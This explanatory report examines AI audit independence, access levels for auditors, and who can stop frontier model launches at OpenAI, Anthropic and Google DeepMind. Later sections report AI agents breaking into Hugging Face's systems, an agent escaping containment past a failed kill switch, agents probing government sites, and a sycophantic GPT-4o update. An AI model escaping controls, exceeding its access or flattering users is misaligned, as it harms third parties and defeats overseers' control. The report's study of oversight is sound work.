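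Clarifai deleted the photographs, although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April 2026, about 12 years after receiving the photographs, and later told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. It did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

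## How is the reviewer kept independent of the developer?

The face matcher's provider chose the photographs, trained the model and ran the group tests, so nobody knows the product better, but the provider also wants to sell it. An independent reviewer examines the same evidence but loses nothing by reporting that the software isn't ready. The reviewer may be an internal auditor, employed by the organisation, or an external one.

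### Why builders are poor judges of their own work

People who build a system tend to repeat their own assumptions when they check it. The engineer whose face detector threw out 18,000 training photographs may well use the same detector to prepare the test photographs. The test would then leave out the faces the software handles worst, and the engineer would have no reason to suspect they were missing. Asking a teammate to check may not help. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away.

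Deadlines make the reviewer's independence harder to maintain. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on AI companies' safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. An engineer who expects a promotion after the launch also has a reason to interpret an ambiguous result generously.

A system's users can be just as partial. The Federal Reserve and the OCC, two US bank regulators, pointed out in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) that users are less likely to challenge a model when its results favour them. A benefits director who sees fraud figures falling may not ask how many honest claimants the software turned away.

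### Six things to check

A contract that describes a reviewer as independent proves little. These six questions are more useful, because an outsider can check the answers.

| Part of independence | Question | Warning sign at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Who appraises the reviewer and can dismiss them? | The reviewer works for the director who promised the launch date |
| Budget | Who can cut the reviewer's money or time? | The project team pays for the review out of whatever is left |
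| Pay | Does the reviewer gain if the system passes? | The reviewer gets a launch bonus or owns shares in the provider |
| Choice of reviewer | Who picks the reviewer? | The provider approaches three auditors and hires the most lenient |
| Access | What can the reviewer see without the developer's consent? | The provider selects the test photographs |
| Freedom to publish | Who can edit, delay or suppress the report? | A confidentiality clause covers bad results |

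An outside auditor can pass most of these checks and still depend on the client. Even with a fixed fee, the auditor may hope for next year's contract. New York's hiring law doesn't solve this problem, since the employer or vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

Auditors in other fields limit how much they earn from one client. According to Brundage and colleagues, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees typically counts as a threat to the firm's independence. Firms that audit frontier AI developers may struggle to stay under that limit because there are few such developers. An auditor with four clients that pay equal fees gets 25% of its fees from each.

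Many people qualified to audit AI companies also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. Other team members could hold shares if they disclosed them, since excluding every shareholder might leave too few experts.

Outsiders often can't check whether a reviewer is independent. Evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and some developers don't name the evaluators they used. AEF-1, an early standard for AI evaluators, addresses part of the problem by requiring evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and prohibiting payment that depends on the result.

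### Three lines of defence

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much they could lose. They commonly divide responsibility for these models into three lines of defence. The business unit that uses a model is the first line and answers for how well it works. Risk staff are the second line. They validate the model and can restrict its use. Internal auditors are the third line. They check whether the other two are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

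The 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, describes a similar division without using the phrase. Its central idea is "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC named three conditions for it:

- Incentives: reviewers are separate from the developers, and their pay reflects the quality of their reviews.
- Competence: reviewers understand both the mathematics and the business that uses the model.
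- Influence: reviewers have explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

The regulators also suggested judging whether reviewers have influence by looking for a pattern of cases in which a review led to a change. An AI company could publish the number of such cases. If its reviewers have examined 40 systems and none was changed as a result, either the systems were unusually good or the company ignored the reviews.

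Banks had to validate software they bought as well as software they built. If the vendor kept its code secret, the bank might have to rely more on checking how small changes in the inputs affected the outputs, and on comparing the results with those of another model or data source. Regulators also expected the bank to compare the outputs of any bought model with its own actual outcomes. The benefits agency could validate the face matcher in the same way.

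### What changed in 2026

US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the old title and the idea of effective challenge, which is that reviewers should have expertise, independence and enough standing to get changes made. But the regulators dropped the advice about reviewers' pay and the expectation of a review at least once a year.

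They also now judge a validation by its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". This is a change of emphasis, since the 2011 guidance already advised judging independence by actions and outcomes, but it gives a bank more room to argue that a reviewer inside the development group is independent enough.

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor control of models.

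The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) because the regulators consider both too new and fast-changing. It still covers other kinds of AI, so a bank that scores loan applications with conventional machine learning has guidance on who should challenge the model. If the bank used a chatbot instead, it would have only a general instruction to choose suitable controls. The regulators promised to ask banks and others for information about AI but had not yet done so in July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

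### An internal audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) adapts auditing methods from aviation, medicine and finance for AI products that have not yet launched. The auditors are employees of the company who are not on the product team. Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, illustrate the process with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool that screens for child abuse.

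1. Scoping. The auditors ask what the system is for and which of the company's principles apply to it. The product team supplies its requirements, and the auditors write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They hardly touch the software at this stage.
2. Mapping. The auditors record who built each part, interview those people and begin a failure mode analysis. Interviews can reveal choices that no accuracy score shows, such as whether the team worried more about false positives or false negatives. In the child abuse tool, a false positive could separate a family and a false negative could cost a child's life.
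3. Artifact collection. The auditors work through a checklist of documents, including the datasheet and model card. If one is missing, they may be able to make the product team write it, or they may write it themselves.
4. Testing. The auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious failures from the analysis. They then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the example, the smile detector works less well for some groups.
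5. Reflection. The auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree a plan of repairs with the engineers. They gather the records into a file that lets someone else reconstruct the main decisions, and write a summary report.

The photo booth could go ahead after the team retrained the detector on more varied faces and asked users to opt in. The company might delay the child abuse tool or cancel it.

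This order helps because the auditors consider who could be hurt before they see any test results. But Raji and colleagues do not settle how close different groups' error rates must be for a system to pass, or how a company should choose which systems to audit. A company could therefore follow all five stages for the photo booth and never audit the riskier tool. Because the examples are invented, they also can't show how well the process works under a real deadline.

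Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the company's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Verma, Padh and Thelisson explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that outsiders distrust internal audits partly because companies rarely share the results. Publishing the summary report would help, especially if it listed the repairs the engineers refused to make.

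### What outside auditors can see

An external auditor is less tied to the company but usually has less access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) compares several kinds of access, and the table follows its distinctions.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Send inputs and study the outputs | Rare failures, hidden abilities and the causes of errors |
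| Some internals (grey-box) | Also see, for example, the probabilities behind each output | Problems that only a full inspection of the model would reveal |
| All internals (white-box) | Inspect the weights, retrain the model and calculate effective attacks | Where a fault came from, and whether the company uses other versions |
| Records and staff (outside-the-box) | Read training data, code and test logs, and interview engineers | Anything that staff concealed or never wrote down |

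An auditor could discover that the face matcher rejects older people more often just by querying it. The auditor would need the provider's records to find out whether the training photographs, the face detector or the match threshold was the cause.

White-box access matters even more for a language model. If a model refuses every request for help with a weapon, an auditor who can only query it can't tell whether it can't provide that help or whether a cleverer request would get an answer. An auditor with the weights could train the refusals away and test what help the model can give. The auditor could also calculate which change to a prompt is most likely to break a safeguard, which is much faster than guessing.

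Internal teams often have this access. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, trusted outside auditors typically see only some of a model's internals, and independent researchers usually get query access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models saw only what ordinary users saw.

Developers have a fair reason to supervise auditors' access to a model's weights, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. The risk of theft doesn't justify refusing access, because auditors can work on the company's premises or on computers it controls.

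### Levels of assurance for frontier models

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). It campaigns for outside audits of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The institute had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans pilot audits but does not aim to become a regular auditor.

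*Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI wrote with researchers from many other organisations, proposes four levels of assurance. The costs are rough guesses.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions, plus a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
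| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Careless safety work; selective reporting of results | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All internals, and any process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

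Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They did not think levels 3 and 4 were feasible yet. They cite an early example of level 1, in which METR, an AI evaluation organisation, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

Stating an audit's level makes it harder for a company to present a three-week test as a full inspection. The level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence in a level 3 audit that the safeguards are poor.

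The scheme's weakness is that it lets the developer pay for the audit at the first two levels, which are the two that auditors could reach soon. The money must come from someone else only from level 3. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on other ways of paying by the end of 2026. Several of them also work for organisations that evaluate AI models or could sell audits, so they have an interest in a larger market.

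*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, August 2026) describes AVERI's first pilot, which tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. After both sides approved the code, AVERI's encrypted questions and the model's weights went into a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer. This prevented Google from seeing the questions and training the model to pass, and prevented AVERI from copying the weights. In this test, though, AVERI still learned about the model only through its answers.

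### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who chooses and pays them comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required the factories to have their pollution audited, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

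They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers made several changes over two years:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the measurements, which they called back-checks.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

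Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit. Some firms worked under both systems and were more honest only under the new one, so the rules probably mattered more than the auditors' character.

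The factories' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its audit rules.

### How far the result carries over to AI

AI companies also choose and pay their auditors, so the same temptation exists. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which one worked. A government that copied only the random assignment might get much less benefit.

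Pollution audits are also easier to check, because a factory's emissions have a legal limit and a second team can measure them again the next week. The face matcher is fairly close to this, since another tester can run the same photographs through the same version and count the errors. But two competent auditors could disagree about whether a frontier model would help someone build a weapon, and the developer may have changed the model before the second auditor arrives.

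Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified auditors, which frontier AI does not yet have. Central payment is easier to copy. Developers could pay a fee to a public body, which would hire the auditors.

Honest reports must also have consequences. Gujarat's regulator could penalise or close a factory that broke pollution limits, and the dirtiest factories had the most to fear. New York's hiring law sets no passing standard, so even an honest audit might change little.

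### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification of a new aircraft on its behalf. Boeing selected, paid and managed the employees who did this work on the 737 MAX. They had excellent access to the aircraft and its engineers, but they lacked most of the other parts of independence.

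In its final report, published in September 2020, a US House of Representatives committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who represented the FAA. In the survey, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

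Brundage and colleagues conclude that delegating audits to the company being audited creates a dangerous conflict of interest. The committee's findings support this, but also show that moving the work to a regulator is not enough, because FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions at Boeing's request. Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020, requiring the FAA to approve each employee who does the delegated work and prohibiting companies from interfering with them.

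### The case for insiders

Congress had reasons to keep using Boeing's staff. US regulators had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became extremely safe, and the FAA had too few specialists to replace them all.

AI companies' own staff have similar advantages. They know which shortcuts the team took and where the records are, while an outsider may spend weeks learning how the data is organised. They can also start reviewing before training begins, when faults in the data are still easy to fix. An external auditor may arrive only two weeks before launch.

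An engineer may also trust a colleague with a doubt that they would not admit to someone who will publish it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that developers and users may be best placed to do some of the validation, as long as an independent party critically reviews their work and adds its own checks.

That arrangement would suit the benefits agency. The provider's engineers could run most of the tests, while an auditor chosen and paid by the agency would repeat a random sample of them, as in Gujarat. The sample could be small. If the provider had recorded 5% of its 8,400 results wrongly, repeating 60 of them would reveal at least one error about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But a back-check can't find a problem in a group nobody tested, so the auditor would also have to compare the provider's tests with the harm analysis and recruit people from any group that was missing.

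## Who inside a company can stop a launch?

Suppose the auditor finds, a week before the benefits agency opens its new service, that the face matcher may reject too many older claimants. Whether the launch goes ahead depends on who must approve it and who can overrule them. At OpenAI, executives decide whether to release a model, but a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can block the release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave the decision to executives or internal councils.

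### Five choices that decide whether the power is real

The most important choice is whether a launch requires approval or goes ahead unless someone objects. In the agency's test, the true rejection rate for claimants over 60 could have been anywhere from 1.7% to 5.2%, and the limit was 2%. If the audit committee can object only to a proven breach, the service opens, because the true rate might be below 2%. The launch would have to wait if the provider had to show that every group's rate was below the limit.

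Requiring the committee's approval also gives the provider a reason to hand over its test results promptly, since taking a month to do so delays its launch by a month. If the committee instead had ten days to object, the provider would benefit from handing over the results late.

The second choice is who can override the decision. A committee only advises if the director of benefits can overrule it. Allowing appeals is reasonable, since the committee could wrongly block a service that would pay people faster, but they should go to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date.

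Appointment and removal matter for a similar reason. If the director can replace the committee's members, they may say no only once.

The committee also needs the right information early enough to use it. Boeing never told the FAA the result of its 2012 simulator test, so it did not have to overrule the agency about it.

Finally, the power to stop a launch may cover only public releases, or it may also cover use inside the organisation. OpenAI was testing its models internally when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

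### How OpenAI decides

Under its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, OpenAI takes a new frontier model through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of senior people from across the company.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or asks for deeper tests.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff report how it could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains.
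4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and suggests changes.
5. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

The Safety Advisory Group therefore has no authority to stop a launch. It is also instructed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

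The committee does have that authority. OpenAI (2025) said in February 2025 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The power became part of an agreement with two states that October, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives the main ones:

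- The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
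- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

The first commitment matters because thresholds cover only dangers that somebody anticipated. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, says in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that its remit also includes chatbots' effects on mental health. The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for those effects. The committee has four members. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left it in 2024.

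The table applies the five choices to OpenAI. It draws on the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocacy groups, and on the coalition's follow-up analysis (2026).

| Choice | OpenAI's arrangement | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, or absence of a no | The committee has a contractual right of approval over safety and security decisions | The contract is not public |
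| Override | The published terms give executives no power to overrule a halt | Almost the same people sit on both boards |
| Appointment and removal | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors | Two-thirds of shareholders can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in a year |
| Information | The chair sees what the company's directors see | The members are part-time and have no known staff of their own |
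| Internal use | The terms cover development as well as deployment | Nobody outside knows what the committee hears about experiments |

### Has OpenAI kept the terms?

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, without meeting resistance, and that at other times its requests for more data before a final review had held up a model. Those delays suggest that launches wait for the committee's approval. But OpenAI hasn't said which models it delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays made anyone safer.

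In September 2026, Not For Private Gain judged that OpenAI had complied with the term on halting releases. It found OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with three others: the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that most of the company's directors be independent. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to oversee the company. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and had not done so by September. The two directors it appointed in July sat on both boards and ran companies that were OpenAI customers.

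The coalition includes long-standing critics of the restructuring, and it based several of its ratings on a lack of public information. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing the committee's contract and the number of staff who support the committee.

The nonprofit's finances create another conflict. It will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that this could lead the committee to favour speed.

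In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, staff made the important decisions long before any launch review. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about any of this. A part-time committee can't supervise every experiment, so the engineers on duty need the authority to stop one and clear rules about when they must.

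### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists oversight arrangements and conditions for halting development among the features that company policies share. The companies differ in who applies those conditions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who both work for the company. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can appoint a majority of its directors. The trust can't block a model directly. It would have to persuade or replace the directors, and the model could launch before it did. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

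Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. But the people who approve the release are colleagues of the people who want it, and the framework gives no outside body a veto.

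OpenAI has the strongest formal design, since its committee answers to a different board and two attorneys general can enforce the terms. But the boards overlap, so the committee is less independent in practice than on paper.

### Three launches that the checks did not stop

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 with users of its Bing search engine in India. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve such releases but had not approved this one. The New York Times reported the trial in 2024, and Microsoft confirmed it after first denying it. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's independent directors heard about the trial only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. They had just left a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned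 it.

Releases rightly needed the joint board's approval, but Microsoft could switch the model on without it. The benefits agency could avoid this problem by giving its audit committee a digital key that the face matcher needs to run.

The second case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. In an account published that May, OpenAI said that the standard tests had looked good and that users in a trial had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, and it went ahead because of the users' reactions.

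The testers could express doubts but could not stop the launch, and their doubts were not quantified. OpenAI said the decision to launch was wrong and promised to block future launches over such concerns even when the measurements look good. That's a sensible change, though someone still has to decide how much concern justifies blocking a launch.

The third case concerns what a company's own rules mean. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour (such as deception or sabotage) that its framework required. If so, OpenAI may have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

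*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It said its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. California's Attorney General would not say whether there was an investigation.

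The critics have the better reading of the text. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. The condition about independent work appears next to this requirement, in the description of the risk. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the safeguards are meant to address that risk and are unnecessary without it. But it published this interpretation in the safety report released with the model. A company that can decide what a rule means on launch day is not much constrained by it. OpenAI could have asked the board committee to approve the interpretation beforehand and published the committee's answer.

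### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. Under a new rule, staff are also expected to pause an activity if it triggers one of the monitoring system's most serious alerts and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

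On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the controls that kept it offline and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before it stopped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, this was the company's second pause in three months and followed reports that its agents had also probed government websites.

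OpenAI has since built a central system, called Control Room, that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Before that, stopping a job could depend on whether a researcher had built a stop function into the program. Now the servers that run the models check for the required permission, and if Control Room fails, frontier models used in research stop producing output. But the system doesn't shorten the time people spend deciding whether to give the order.

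The pauses were short, and OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how quickly work can resume. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level |
| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest training run |
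| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level |
| By 11 September | Had launched Astra |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described stronger safeguards for the release, so the company can argue that it met the condition. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising these safeguards, because the company had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level and had not done so. The objection is a good one, because setting a standard early is meant to prevent a company from fitting the standard to a model it already wants to sell.

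Companies have also held models back. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, saying it needed to run more safety tests, and released it that August. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because it was unusually good at finding security flaws, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. Both companies chose these limits themselves, so the cases show that executives will sometimes accept a delay, but not that anyone could have forced them to.

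Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But three weeks earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had accidentally left the models in an environment that was not sealed off. The incident was less serious than OpenAI's, but it weakens the claim that Anthropic had no reason to pause.

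### Safety cases and new reviews

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aircraft makers and nuclear plant operators already write them. For the face matcher, the main claim might be that no group of claimants faces a rejection rate above 2%. It would rest on supporting claims, each with its own evidence. One might be that the test included enough people over 60. A reviewer can reject the whole case if one essential claim lacks adequate support, so the burden of proving that the system is safe falls on the provider.

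In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for training frontier models and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. New abilities can appear at each capability level, so evidence about one model may not apply to the next.

OpenAI's new safety reviews take place between research, internal use and public release, and the company relies mainly on different safeguards at each stage. In research, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to make a model behave. A model's behaviour matters more once staff use it for real work outside that containment. OpenAI will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them.

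These reviews close part of the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. They would be more convincing if OpenAI published how often it sent a model back after a review.

### What the staff think

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

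OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face case shows that Anthropic is right about internal models.

A news report can't establish how many employees hold these views or whether their fears are correct. Still, they have seen the models and the test results, and most of them would gain financially from a successful launch. They should have a formal way to raise their doubts with the people who can stop a launch. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework or ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Neither right lets an employee delay a release while someone investigates.

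### Can a company bind itself while its rivals race?

A company that delays a model may lose customers, investors and researchers to a competitor that doesn't. Several companies acknowledge this problem in their policies.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the rival has done so, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) described the policy more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk.

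Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack and a rival's block 90%. OpenAI could lower its own rate to 95% but not to 90%. This limit prevents the two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other. But five times as many harmful requests would get through OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI itself would judge whether that was a meaningful increase in risk. If a third company then released a model that blocked only 50%, the minimum would fall again.

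One argument for such a clause is that withholding a model prevents little harm if criminals can already use a similar one from a rival, and may let the less careful company take the market. The argument is weaker when the second model is cheaper or better, or when defenders are still repairing the damage from the first.

Whenever the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's safeguards, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. This less visible provision may matter more than the special clause, because it lets a rival's release influence an ordinary decision without the public announcement that the clause requires.

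Anthropic has changed its policy more openly. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

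These changes suggest that companies facing strong competition are unlikely to keep promises they can rewrite. SB 53 helps only a little, because it requires OpenAI to follow its published Frontier Governance Framework but lets the company amend it, provided it publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days. The Delaware and California terms are harder to escape, because OpenAI agreed to them with officials who can take it to court. They also forbid the company's directors from considering shareholders' profits in safety decisions, though directors could still argue that falling behind a reckless rival would harm the mission.

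The pauses show that a company can stop for about two weeks while its rivals continue, but nobody has yet tested whether one would stop for six months. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors, but notes that agreement could be difficult. OpenAI has since proposed common capability limits that no developer would pass without showing that its safeguards work. The proposal does not specify the first limit or how a company would qualify to go beyond it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

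## Can outside auditors or governments stop a launch?

Governments can stop a launch where the law requires their approval, as US law does for many medical devices and Chinese law does for public chatbots. Outside auditors rarely have that power. The main exception is in the EU, where a private assessor can refuse a certificate that some products need before sale. Six US technology companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, but the promise gives those auditors no authority over releases.

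### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The executives were the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four layers of checks that each company agreed to:

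1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

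The accord doesn't let auditors delay a release. They assess the company's controls, not whether a particular model is fit to launch. The board committee comes closest to having the power to stop a launch because it must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord doesn't require the fixes to come first. A company could therefore receive a critical audit, release the model and repair the fault afterward.

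The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee on compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start work a month before the companies have the standards that the auditors are supposed to check.

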